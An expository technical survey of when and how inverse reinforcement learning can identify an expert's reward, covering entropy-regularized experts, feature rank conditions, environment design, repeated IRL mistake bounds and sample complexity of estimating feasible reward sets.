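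### State-only rewards with an entropy bonus

Cao and colleagues work out when a state-only reward can explain a regularized expert at all. If no action has a reward of its own, the expert can prefer one action to another only because of where they lead. Its policy must then satisfy

λ[log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)]v(s′)

for some function v on the states, where b is any fixed reference action. That makes n(k − 1) equations in n unknowns, so most policies don't satisfy them.

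In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and a true reward of (0, 0.5, 1), the expert goes to the three states 19.9%, 31.2% and 48.9% of the time. Dividing log(31.2/19.9) by 0.9 gives 0.5, so the researcher recovers the x that an unregularized expert would not have revealed. The researcher can also test whether the reward depends only on the state, because these percentages would then be the same wherever the expert starts. If the expert went to state 2 more often from state 1 than from state 3, no state-only reward would fit. When the equations for v have no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using a least-squares one. The resulting reward still reproduces the policy and depends on the action as little as possible, in one sense, but it is only a selection from the rewards that fit.

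More than one state-only reward may fit the expert's policy. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The expert's policy identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of such links connect all the states. A knight on a chessboard fails this test because each move changes the colour of its square, so only squares of the same colour are linked. The knight spends every other turn on a white square whatever it does, so an added reward for white squares would never change its moves, with or without an entropy bonus.

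This condition corrects a 2018 result by Fu and colleagues on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Their method trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of a policy in training. The classifier's score is the sum of a state-only term, meant to be the reward, and a shaping term. Cao and colleagues found that the 2018 paper did not specify the role of actions precisely, and that its conditions are not sufficient on some readings. Kang lists four requirements for the method to recover the reward: a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, states that are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training that reaches the exact equilibrium. At that equilibrium the score equals log π(a|s), which can be computed directly from the expert's policy, and how it splits into reward and shaping depends entirely on the assumptions.

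*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a different condition for state-only rewards. It requires the matrix P − I to have rank n − 1, where P holds the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and argues that this holds with high probability when there are many states. The condition can't be sufficient without further assumptions, because P − I could have this rank even if all actions had the same transition probabilities, and the expert would then behave identically under every state-only reward.

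### Linear features with an entropy bonus

A rank condition also shows when a linear reward can be identified from two regularized experts that share it but act in different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) treats the two experts' value functions and the d weights as 2n + d unknowns. Linear equations require both experts' policies to imply the same reward and that reward to be a weighted sum of the features. If the matrix of these equations has rank 2n + d, the reward is fully determined. If the features can produce a constant reward, the rank is at most 2n + d − 1, and a matrix of that rank determines the reward up to a constant.

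Rolland and colleagues test this on a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The model has 400 states, which combine 20 levels of capital with 20 of productivity, and productivity changes on its own. With unrestricted rewards, the matrix for two experts has a rank of 552, but identification requires 799. They then assume that the reward is linear in three features: sales, capital after depreciation and investment. The rank becomes 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the two experts' behaviour determines the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

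The three features help by ruling out rewards that depend only on productivity. The firm cannot influence productivity, so such a reward would never affect its decisions. With unrestricted rewards, no number of experts would therefore be enough to identify the reward. Adding a feature that depended only on productivity would make that feature's weight impossible to recover.

Rolland and colleagues write that their results also hold for any strongly convex regularizer, which seems too broad. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's penalty on squared probabilities is strongly convex, yet behaviour under it can leave the gap between two actions undetermined. The extension also requires, at minimum, that the expert takes every action with positive probability.

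Regularization also does not help if there are more unknown reward weights than equations. Bergerault and colleagues study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a regularized follower responds, as poachers might respond to a ranger's patrols. If the follower has five possible actions, its responses to one patrol strategy provide four independent log-odds, and therefore four equations. A researcher cannot determine more than four unknown weights from these responses, however often the ranger repeats the strategy.

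### Sparse and low-rank rewards

Some recent work replaces a list of features with a general assumption that the reward is simple. A sparse reward has few non-zero entries. A low-rank reward is a table whose rows, for instance one per task or time step, are all combinations of a few shared patterns. Shehab and colleagues use both assumptions in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). As *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their method, it recovers one agent's changing reward by minimizing the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values and a common substitute for its rank. The method needs a known model with finitely many states and actions. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers many agents, each with its own mixture of a few shared rewards, and imposes low rank on the logarithms of their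 policies.

Both approaches rely on entropy regularization because they need finite log-probabilities for actions, which an expert that always takes its best action does not provide.

The cone argument still applies to sparse rewards, since the rewards that are non-zero only in two given states form a two-dimensional linear class. In the three-state example, (0, x, 1) has at most two non-zero entries and fits for every x up to 1. Allowing only one non-zero entry leaves (0, 0, 1), if we ignore ties, but this amounts to assuming that x is zero. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present a method based on Ng and Russell's that chooses the reward with the largest difference between the expert's actions and the alternatives, with an optional penalty that favours sparse rewards. In this example it would treat states 1 and 2 alike and return x = 0 for every expert that goes to state 3.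 We can't learn how this expert values state 2 from a preference for simple explanations, although that preference is reasonable.

### When the true reward lies outside the class

Sometimes the expert's behaviour shows that the class is wrong. Suppose the expert in the two-state example always switches. Staying once in state 1 would add a third of a discounted visit to state 1 and remove a third of one from state 2. Staying once in state 2 would do the reverse. No state-only reward makes both changes worse for the expert, so only constant rewards fit, and they make the expert indifferent between all policies. The same is true of an expert that always stays, so two of the four deterministic policies fit only constant rewards within this class.

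Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities, turns this into a general test. A linear class contains no reward that makes the policy strictly optimal if and only if some weighted mixture of the one-off deviations leaves the total of every feature unchanged. Deviations cancel more easily when there are fewer features, so small classes are easier to refute. The assumption of an anchor action can never fail the test within one environment, because we can shape any reward to satisfy it.

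Some algorithms return a reward even when no weights in the class make the policy optimal. The algorithm in the Brown University slides does this by replacing the requirement that the policy be optimal with a soft penalty. A researcher who doesn't check the size of that penalty will not notice the failure.

Even a clear finding that no state-only reward fits a policy does not show which assumption was wrong. The agent may care about its actions, or it may care only about states but discount non-exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume exponential discounting, whereas much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically.

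A wrong class is worse when it fits the data. The passenger who dislikes the blue bus always takes the red one, and within the state-only class this implies that she likes the park. The fit is perfect and the reward is unique up to scaling, so the researcher has no reason to suspect a mistake. Her behavior would reveal it only if the bus company swapped the routes.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found both outcomes for wrong assumptions about discount factors rather than features. It considers several experts that share a reward but discount the future differently, and tests discount factors on a grid with steps of 0.01. In the domains designed for the test, a reward that reproduced the experts' policies existed only when the discount factors were correct, so wrong values could be detected. In a toy domain with two experts, every pair of discount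 factors gave a reward that fitted and was unique up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards had generalization errors above 0.5 on new tasks.

The justification for a set of features therefore has to come mostly from outside the observed behaviour. The investment model's features are fairly well justified, because they are quantities from a firm's accounts and economic theory implies that they matter for profit. Even so, Rolland and colleagues note that empirical work in economics often rejects simple reward specifications. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows features to be hand-designed or to be representations from a pretrained model. Pretrained representations are harder to justify, because it may be unclear what they measure or whether the expert cares about it.

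Identifying the reward matters much less if the aim is only to perform as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng assume a reward that is linear in known features and do not claim to recover it. A policy that matches the expert's discounted total of every feature earns the same reward as the expert for any weights, so errors in the weights do no harm. However, leaving out a feature can still cause problems. If the driver in the demonstrations keeps away from cyclists but no feature measures the distance to them, a car could match the driver on every listed feature and still pass much too close to cyclists.

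## Identifying the reward from several tasks

Swapping the two bus routes lets an observer distinguish the passenger who likes the park from the one who dislikes the blue bus, which was impossible under the old timetable however long the observer watched. Amin and Singh turn this idea into a method for rewards that depend only on the state. The researcher chooses an environment, observes the expert's optimal policy there, then chooses another. Each environment adds its own linear inequalities on the n rewards, so the set of compatible rewards is the intersection of the sets from the separate environments.

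The intersection of the feasible reward sets can shrink with every new environment, but it never narrows to a single reward. If the expert's actions are strictly optimal in every environment, each set contains a ball around the true reward, so the intersection contains the smallest of these balls. The researcher can only try to make the intersection small, preferably with few environments.

### Locating a reward with lotteries

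In the three-state example, the expert's behaviour left both (0, x, 1) and (x, 0, 1) possible for every x from 0 to 1. Closing state 3 would show which form is right. Suppose it is (0, x, 1).

To find x, the researcher gives an agent in state 2 a choice between staying there for good and a lottery. The lottery leads to state 3 with probability p and to state 1 with probability 1 − p, and the agent then remains wherever it lands. Staying is worth x at every later step and the lottery is worth p on average, so the agent stays if x is above p and takes the lottery if it is below. If x is 0.7, the agent stays at p = 0.5, takes the lottery at p = 0.75 and stays at p = 0.625. After these three environments, the researcher knows that x lies between 0.625 and 0.75, and each further environment halves the interval. Economists have long measured utility by asking people about such gambles, whereas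 here the researcher only observes the agent's choices.

With more states, the researcher first has to find the best and the worst. Amin and Singh pair the states and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. All pairs fit into one environment, so each environment eliminates half of the candidates. For each remaining state, the researcher then offers the agent a lottery between the best and the worst state. Each environment again covers all of these states, and the researcher adjusts the odds for each state separately from one environment to the next. The number of environments is of order log(n/ε). With 100 states and ε = 0.01, the researcher needs 7 environments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 6 for the lotteries, 20 in total.

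This works only if the researcher can send the agent from any state to any other with any probability, which Amin and Singh themselves call unrealistic.

### Choosing from a limited list of environments

When the researcher can only choose environments from a given list, Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume of the set of compatible rewards. At each step, their greedy method picks the environment that would remove the most volume if the expert gave the response that removes the least. An environment never removes more volume later in the sequence than it would have earlier. From this they derive that if the best possible strategy is sure to remove a certain volume with m environments, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume with m ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the initial volume.

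The logarithm can be large because volumes in many dimensions can be extremely small. If the researcher wants to narrow 98 open rewards to a tenth of their range each, only about 10⁻⁹⁸ of the original volume may remain. So ε has to be at least that small a share of V, and the guarantee allows the greedy method over 200 times as many environments as the best strategy. Volume is also an imperfect measure, since a set with almost no volume can still be long in one direction, which leaves some rewards nearly unknown.

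The greedy method did much better in the experiment than this guarantee suggests. An agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid, and the researcher controls only where the walls go. One random square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the other 94 have none, with γ = 0.8. In each round, the greedy method compares 10 randomly generated mazes, using 1,000 rewards drawn from the compatible set to estimate volumes. Two simpler methods use random mazes without comparing them. Every method then selects one compatible reward using a rule based on Ng and Russell's, with the penalty that favours sparse rewards.

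After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27 over 20 runs for the greedy method and 0.97 for the better of the two random methods. The greedy method reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of 100 mazes and the best penalty setting. The difference between 0.97 and 0.27 matters because an error of 0.97 is about as large as missing a square worth 1. The rule for selecting the final reward probably makes all the methods look better, though, because it prefers rewards with many zeros and the true reward has 94 of them.

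### A known reward fixes the scale

Lotteries compare the agent's rewards only with each other, so they don't determine the scale. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this ambiguity by adding a known reward. The expert maximizes θ + R, where θ is unknown and the same in every task, and R is known and specific to the task. In their self-driving car example, R rewards completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, while θ contains what a good driver cares about in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

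Suppose that a day at the park is worth 1 more than a day at home to one passenger and 10 more to another. Without R, the two behave alike in every environment. If the researcher adds a reward of 5 for every day at home, the first stays home and the second still goes to the park. Because the researcher knows the size of the added reward, it provides a scale for measuring how much more each passenger values the park.

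Amin and colleagues prove that two state-only rewards θ and θ′ have the same optimal policies in all such tasks only if they differ by a constant. The proof sets R to −θ′. The total reward under θ′ is then zero in every state, so every policy is optimal. Under θ, the total reward is θ − θ′, and unless this difference is constant, it is higher in some state j than in some state i. If an agent in i can either stay or move to j permanently, staying is optimal under θ′ but not under θ. To remove the constant as well, they fix the reward of one reference state at 0 and assume that all others lie between −1 and 1.

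The researcher also has to know how much the expert values R. If a passenger values each unit of payment at half a unit of reward, she maximizes θ + R/2. A researcher who assumes she maximizes θ + R will infer 2θ instead of θ, though the proportions between states will be right.

### Binary search with a known reward

Theorem 1 of Amin and colleagues states that order log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough to find every component of θ to within ε. All the tasks use the same environment. In every state except the reference state, the expert can either stay or move to the reference state, where it then remains forever and collects nothing. Staying in state s brings θ(s) + R(s) at every step. The expert therefore stays if θ(s) is above −R(s) and leaves if it is below, and the researcher can choose R(s) to halve the interval of possible values. For θ(s) = 0.3, the first four tasks go as follows:

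| Known R(s) | θ(s) + R(s), unknown to the researcher | Expert | θ(s) must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | stays | 0 and 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | 0 and 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| −0.375 | −0.075 | leaves | 0.25 and 0.375 |

The interval starts with a length of 2. After m demonstrations its length is 2^(1−m), so its midpoint is at most 2^(−m) away from θ(s), and log₂(1/ε) demonstrations, rounded up, are enough. The choice in each state depends only on that state's own reward, so the researcher can run all the searches at once, and the number of demonstrations does not depend on the number of states. This proves the theorem. For ε = 0.01, for example, the researcher needs 7 demonstrations.

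However, each demonstration here includes the expert's choice in every state. With 100 states, 7 demonstrations contain 693 choices. A person can only be in one state at a time, so they would have to start from each state in turn to demonstrate these choices.

### Why the answer is never exact

There are kⁿ deterministic policies, so m demonstrations can produce at most k^(nm) different records. This holds even if the researcher chooses each task based on the earlier demonstrations, because the earlier policies then determine the next task. The researcher's estimate depends only on the record, so there are at most k^(nm) possible estimates. Since θ can take infinitely many values, most of them will not be among these estimates, however many demonstrations the researcher sees.

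The same count gives a lower bound on the number of demonstrations. An estimate is right to within ε for a cube of rewards with sides of 2ε, while the possible rewards fill a cube with sides of 2 in n − 1 dimensions. Covering the large cube takes at least (1/ε)^(n−1) small ones, so k^(nm) must be at least that large, or

m ≥ (1 − 1/n) log_k(1/ε).

With 100 states, two actions and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 6.6, so any method needs at least 7 demonstrations to guarantee this accuracy, and the binary search uses exactly 7.

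The argument does not apply if only finitely many rewards are possible. For example, if the researcher knows that every state is worth either 0 or 1, one demonstration with R(s) = −0.5 in every state except the reference state identifies θ exactly, because the expert stays in the states worth 1 and leaves the others.

### Tasks that the researcher does not choose

Amin and colleagues also consider a machine that acts for a person in one task after another, such as fetching coffee and then driving to work. The tasks may be chosen adversarially. In each task the machine proposes a policy. If the policy's value is within ε of the best possible, the person does nothing. Otherwise the policy counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates an optimal one. Amin and colleagues multiply all values by 1 − γ, so ε is an average loss per step.

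A vector x of state occupancies describes each policy, and the policy's value is (θ + R)·x. There are d = n − 1 unknowns, since the reference state drops out. The machine keeps an ellipsoid that contains every θ still possible. This ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d, and the machine acts as if θ were the ellipsoid's centre c.

Suppose that the machine's policy x is a mistake and the person demonstrates x*. Then (θ + R)·(x* − x) is greater than ε. The machine chose x because it was the best policy for c + R, so (c + R)·(x* − x) is at most 0. Subtracting one from the other removes R and leaves

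(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

So θ lies on one side of a plane through the ellipsoid's centre. The machine discards the half on the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. By a standard result on linear programming, the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one.

The volume cannot keep shrinking, because rewards close to θ always survive. Any discarded θ′ has (θ′ − c)·(x* − x) below 0, which makes (θ − θ′)·(x* − x) greater than ε. The entries of an occupancy vector add up to at most 1, so those of x* − x add up to at most 2 in absolute value, and θ′ must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in some component. Allowing for a θ in a corner of the cube of possible rewards, the ellipsoid always contains a ball of radius ε/4. Comparing this with the volume at the start shows that the machine makes at most

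2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however many tasks there are.

Nature can force any method to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Each task tests one component of θ, and nature sets R so that, given everything the machine has learned, that component plus R is as likely to be positive as negative. The machine can then only guess, and each answer halves the interval of possible values for that component alone. The researcher's binary search avoided the factor d because each demonstration revealed the sign for all states at once.

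| At ε = 0.1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removed by each mistake, at least | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Mistakes the machine can make, at most | 1,065 | 121,000 |
| Expected mistakes nature can force, at least | 5 | 50 |
| Upper limit for d features, with a loss of 0.1 before scaling | 1,571 | 214,000 |

The last row is for linear reward classes, where the bound depends on the number of features, d, and not on the number of states. Amin and colleagues divide the features by d to make the proof work. This also divides the loss by d, so an ε of 0.1 in their bound allows an actual loss of 1 with 10 features and 10 with 100 features. Keeping the actual loss at 0.1 requires an ε of 0.1/d, which raises the limit by about half for 10 features and about three quarters for 100.

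### Few mistakes do not imply identification

If the same task repeats forever, the machine soon stops making mistakes and learns nothing more about θ. The bound doesn't limit when mistakes happen, so a new kind of task may still produce one after a million satisfactory tasks.

Amin and colleagues show that θ is within ε of the centre c once no possible task could lead to another mistake. This is because when R is −c, the machine estimates every reward to be zero and may choose any policy. If some component of θ differs from the corresponding component of c by more than ε, the machine can still make a mistake in a task where it chooses between that component and zero. But a machine that cannot choose its tasks has no guarantee of being given such a task.

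They then let the machine choose R while the environment stays fixed. In some environments this cannot work. If some reward v adds the same amount to every policy's total, no choice of R will show how much of v is contained in θ. They measure how far an environment is from this case by its spread. To compute it, take the occupancy vectors of all K policies, subtract their average, and find the smallest of the d singular values of the resulting matrix. If the spread is positive, some sequence of order d² log(d/ε) tasks brings every component of c to within

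ε√((K − 1)/2) / spread

of the truth. With 10 states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and the square root is about 23. Using only 10 well-chosen policies reduces it to about 2, though the spread usually falls as well. The proof also lets the machine break every tie in the worst possible way, which depends on the unknown θ. It therefore shows that a suitable sequence exists, not how to find it.

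When the reward depends on the action, varying R in a single environment cannot identify the reward, because rewards that differ by potential shaping still lead to the same behavior. If a researcher paid the passengers to take the blue bus, the one who likes the park and the one who dislikes the blue bus would change buses at the same payment, so the researcher has to change the routes to tell them apart.

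### Corrections instead of complete policies

In a more realistic version, the person watches the machine act and objects when it takes an action that is more than ε worse than the best one. The person then shows how to continue from that state. Amin and colleagues start the demonstration there because a person who began the task again might never reach the state where the machine went wrong.

A single demonstration is now a random sample of what the person would do, so the machine averages a batch of corrections before it cuts the ellipsoid. The bound on mistakes grows to order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the constants in the proof give about 300,000 corrections per batch and about 400 million in total. (The theorem states a much smaller batch size, but the inequality in the proof does not hold for it.) These are worst-case figures, but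 the total is far more than any person could supply.

### Two environments are enough with an entropy bonus

For an expert with an entropy bonus, the policy in one environment leaves only the n values in v open. A second environment gives another formula for the same reward, with its own values. Setting the two equal gives

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a)v₁(s′) + λ log π₁(a|s) = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a)v₂(s′) + λ log π₂(a|s)

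for every state and action. These are nk equations in 2n unknowns. Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues states that if the environments differ enough, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues turn "enough" into a condition that a researcher can check. In their Theorem 3, two policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35 every time, as required. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares where one expert's moves went astray 40% of the time and the other's 20%.

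The environments may even differ only in the discount factor. In the two-state example with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the agent that prefers state 2 and the agent that prefers state 1 both go to state 2 with probability 0.73. At γ = 0.9, the agent that prefers state 2 goes there with probability 0.86, and the other agent does so with probability 0.35. For either agent, the probabilities at the two discount factors determine all four rewards up to a constant. Without the bonus, observing the agent at both discount factors would show only which policy is optimal at each.

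An entropy bonus fixes the scale in the same way as a known reward, but only if the researcher knows its weight λ, because doubling both λ and all the rewards would not change the expert's behaviour.

The rank condition assumes that the environments are known exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated policies or transition probabilities can have large effects if the equations are nearly redundant. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the transition matrices are known to within an error of ε, the condition holds when the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the threshold is 0.028.

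### What no environment on the list can reveal

In the investment model, where the firm could not influence productivity, even unlimited experts were not enough to identify an unrestricted reward. Rolland and colleagues prove the same whenever part of the state is exogenous, meaning that it develops independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, like the weather or the stock market. This holds even if the exogenous part behaves differently in each environment.

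A passenger's enjoyment of sunshine never affects which bus she takes, so her choice of bus can't reveal it, with or without entropy regularization. Amin and Singh's lotteries would reveal it only because their researcher can offer her a choice between sun and rain. As long as nobody can offer this choice, not knowing how much she likes the sun does little harm, since the researcher can predict her choice of bus without knowing this.

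### Choosing environments to save demonstrations

Two environments may be enough in principle, but the researcher still has to decide which ones to use and how often. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose environments to make good use of a small number of demonstrations. They observe one trajectory at a time rather than a full policy. They assume that the expert takes better actions with higher probability, so action frequencies again give information about reward magnitudes. From the trajectories so far, they compute a probability distribution over rewards. For each available environment, they find the policy with the smallest expected loss under this distribution, and they choose the environment where that smallest loss is largest.

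Unlike Amin and Singh's volume, this criterion ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect performance in any available environment. If the expected loss falls to zero in all of them, the average reward under the distribution gives an optimal policy in each, even if the reward isn't identified. In one example, the expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares in a maze. Repeating the same maze would show only that goal, while a series of new mazes reveals all three.

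Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide guarantees for a similar approach. They assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the expert is entropy-regularized with a known λ. They measure the information in an environment by the curvature of the expert's best achievable total with respect to the reward weights. They first go through the environments in turn, then repeatedly choose the one that adds the most information. The worst loss over the environments on the list then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that depends on the number of identifiable weights but not on the length of the list. In environments outside the list, the loss may include an additional term that remains however many demonstrations are collected.

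The experiments used 100 random mazes with 49 squares each. Choosing mazes by information from the start reached the same loss with 20 trajectories as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The guarantees cover the version with a first phase, which caught up only after about 60 trajectories. In smaller random environments, the benefit depended on how much the environments differed, and there was none when they all provided the same information about the reward.

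The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An entropy-regularized expert moves randomly in such a maze, which reveals that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. An expert without the entropy bonus would be just as indifferent, but it could follow any fixed route, and the researcher would learn nothing. The criterion also depends on the bonus, because without the bonus the curvature is zero at almost any weights and every environment would appear equally uninformative.

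### Choosing tasks for a person

How realistic this is depends first on what the researcher can change. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that moving objects or adding obstacles costs little, and that a different car or time of day gives a driver a new environment. Villin and colleagues mention changing the friction of objects in a robotics laboratory or the road conditions in a driving simulator, where the expensive part is the skilled operator who gives each demonstration. These changes are few and modest, whereas the lotteries require the researcher to choose transition probabilities freely. In economics, a researcher can usually change nothing. Rolland and colleagues suggest using changes that happen anyway, by observing one expert that adapts as its environment develops. This requires the environment to change while the reward stays the same, but for Danish car taxes the environment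 hardly changed.

The person also has to act optimally in every task, including unfamiliar ones, though small mistakes cause only small errors in the estimate. In the binary search for θ = 0.3, staying at R = −0.25 is better than leaving by only 0.05 per step. If the person leaves by mistake, later answers lead the researcher to an estimate of 0.25, which is also off by 0.05. In general, if the person never accepts a loss of more than δ per step, the estimate is off by at most δ + ε.

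Consistent departures from optimality do more harm, because repeating the task doesn't expose them. A person who overrates small chances will take lotteries she should refuse, and the researcher will conclude that she values her current state less than she does. Changing the environment makes such departures more likely, since the person has had no time to adapt. If the bus company swaps the routes, a passenger who likes the park may board the red bus out of habit, which is also what a passenger who dislikes the blue bus would do.

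## Estimating the feasible set from data

The explicit formula for the feasible reward set requires the exact transition probabilities and the expert's complete policy. Researchers usually have to estimate both from samples, and in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), Metelli and colleagues asked how many samples that takes. Their method estimates the whole feasible set rather than singling out the expert's true reward, so choosing one reward from the set requires a separate IRL algorithm.

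### How errors carry over to the set

Every feasible reward comes from a value function V and the losses ζ from actions that the expert never takes. To find a counterpart in the estimated set, Metelli and colleagues keep V and ζ and recompute the reward with the estimated transition probabilities P̂ and the estimated policy. For each state s and action a, the two rewards differ by at most

ζ(s,a)·1[a wrongly counted as taken] + γ |Σ (P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)) V(s′)|.

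For the passenger who likes the park, V is 9 at home and 10 at the park. Suppose the researcher estimates that the red bus from home reaches the park 95% of the time, when it always does. The expected V of the next day falls from 10 to 9.95, so the counterpart reward for boarding at home is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, while the original reward is 0. If the researcher also believed that she sometimes takes the blue bus from the park, her loss from doing so would have to be 0 instead of 0.9, and the reward for that bus would be off by 0.9.

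If the expert is deterministic, one query per state reveals its whole policy, and further samples are needed only to estimate the transitions. If the expert randomizes among several actions, observing one of them in each state is enough to ensure that every feasible reward is close to some reward in the estimated set. Ensuring that every estimated reward is also close to a feasible one requires observing all the actions the expert uses in each state.

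### Sampling for a known target environment

The researcher in the 2021 paper has a simulator of the source environment, which returns a random next state for any state and action. The expert is deterministic and will say what it would do in any state. The researcher wants to use the reward in a target environment with the same states and actions, and knows the target's transition probabilities and discount factor γ′.

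The simplest strategy queries all nk state-action pairs equally often. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, no value exceeds R_max/(1 − γ). After N queries of a pair, the estimated average value of the next state is off by roughly R_max/((1 − γ)√N), and the reward by γ times that. In the target environment, an error repeated at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ′) times as much. Setting the total equal to ε, solving for N and multiplying by the number of pairs gives a sample bound of order

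γ² R_max² nk / ((1 − γ)² (1 − γ′)² ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, one of which depends on the permitted probability of failure δ. Here ε is the error in the optimal action values in the target.

With both discount factors at 0.9 and R_max = 1, an ε of 1 requires about 8,100 queries per pair. A policy computed from the estimated reward can then lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ′) = 20. This bound is uninformative because values lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires an ε of 0.05, and therefore about 3.2 million queries per pair.

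A second strategy, TRAVEL, spends the queries more selectively. In each round, an IRL algorithm picks a reward from the current estimate of the set. The next batch of queries then goes where it most reduces the worst remaining error among policies that are nearly optimal for that reward in the target. For an action that falls short of the best one by Δ(s,a), Metelli and colleagues obtain a second limit on the number of queries, of order

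γ² R_max² ε₀² / ((1 − γ)² Δ(s,a)² ε²),

where ε₀ is the accuracy reached in the previous round. Clearly bad actions therefore need fewer queries. The guarantee for either strategy concerns one reward in the true set and one in the estimated set, both fixed in advance.

### What the target environment has to be like

An accurate estimate of the source's feasible set is not enough for transfer, because rewards in that set may lead to different behaviour in another environment. Metelli and colleagues exclude this by assuming that every reward feasible in the source is also feasible for the policy the expert would follow in the target. They call the assumption unavoidable in their setting, because ζ cannot be determined from behaviour in one environment.

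The assumption is very strong. It fails for the swapped bus routes, where the woman who likes the park and the woman who dislikes the blue bus choose differently.

The bus example generalizes. Shaping the zero reward with any function v or its negative −v gives a feasible reward in the source. If a reward and its negative are both feasible in the target, no action there has a positive advantage under either, so all actions tie. Every reward that makes all actions tie in the source must therefore do the same in the target. A slowed-down copy of the source with a suitably more patient agent would meet this condition, but two environments that differ in any ordinary way would not.

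The transfer experiment in the paper does not satisfy it either, at least for unrestricted rewards. An agent moves on a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle in the centre that pushes it back with probability 0.8 in the source and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in the four targets. Copying the expert's policy worked when source and target were the same and did worse the more they differed. TRAVEL, with a rule that chooses the reward with the largest minimum gap between the expert's action and the alternatives, led to an optimal policy. All the experiments used rewards that depend only on the state. This restriction and the selection rule probably explain the successful transfer, since the feasible set for unrestricted rewards also contains rewards that would have failed.

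In a chain of six states with ten actions, TRAVEL came close to optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed to do better when samples were few. Lindner and colleagues later tested a modified TRAVEL in the same environment with a looser standard, a loss below 40% of the gap between the best and the worst policy. TRAVEL needed 76 samples to meet this standard and uniform sampling needed 78, so TRAVEL's advantage appears only under a stricter standard.

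### Measuring the distance between two sets

A guarantee for two rewards fixed in advance gives little information about the rest of the set. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) therefore requires the whole estimated set to be close to the true one. It considers an undiscounted process that ends after H steps and may have different transition probabilities at each step. The paper measures closeness by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference over all states, actions and steps.

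Both directions are necessary, because an estimate can satisfy one and still be useless. The set of all rewards includes every feasible reward, and a set containing only the zero reward includes no infeasible ones. Lindner and colleagues, who use a similar pair of conditions, compare them to recall and precision.

Metelli and colleagues limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Without this limit, the distance between two feasible sets that differ by only a slight tilt would be infinite, because the sets are cones. But with the limit, the counterpart of a reward may fall outside the range. Let ρ be the largest possible difference between a reward and its counterpart. The counterpart then has a size of at most 1 + ρ, so dividing it by 1 + ρ brings it back into the range, and it stays feasible because the set is a cone. The original reward and the rescaled counterpart differ by at most 2ρ/(1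 + ρ), so small errors in the transition probabilities produce only small errors in the set.

This stability can disappear when the researcher restricts the reward class. Suppose that the red bus reaches the park 51% of the time and the blue bus 50%, that both otherwise go home, and that the passenger chooses the red bus for a single trip. If her reward depends only on the state, her choice implies that the park is worth at least as much to her as home. If the researcher estimates the red bus's probability as 49%, the same choice implies that home is worth at least as much as the park. A reward of 1 for the park and −1 for home is then at a distance of 1 from the nearest compatible reward, even though the estimate is off by only two percentage points. With unrestricted rewards, adding 0.02 to the reward for boarding the red bus would be enough to make it compatible with the estimate.

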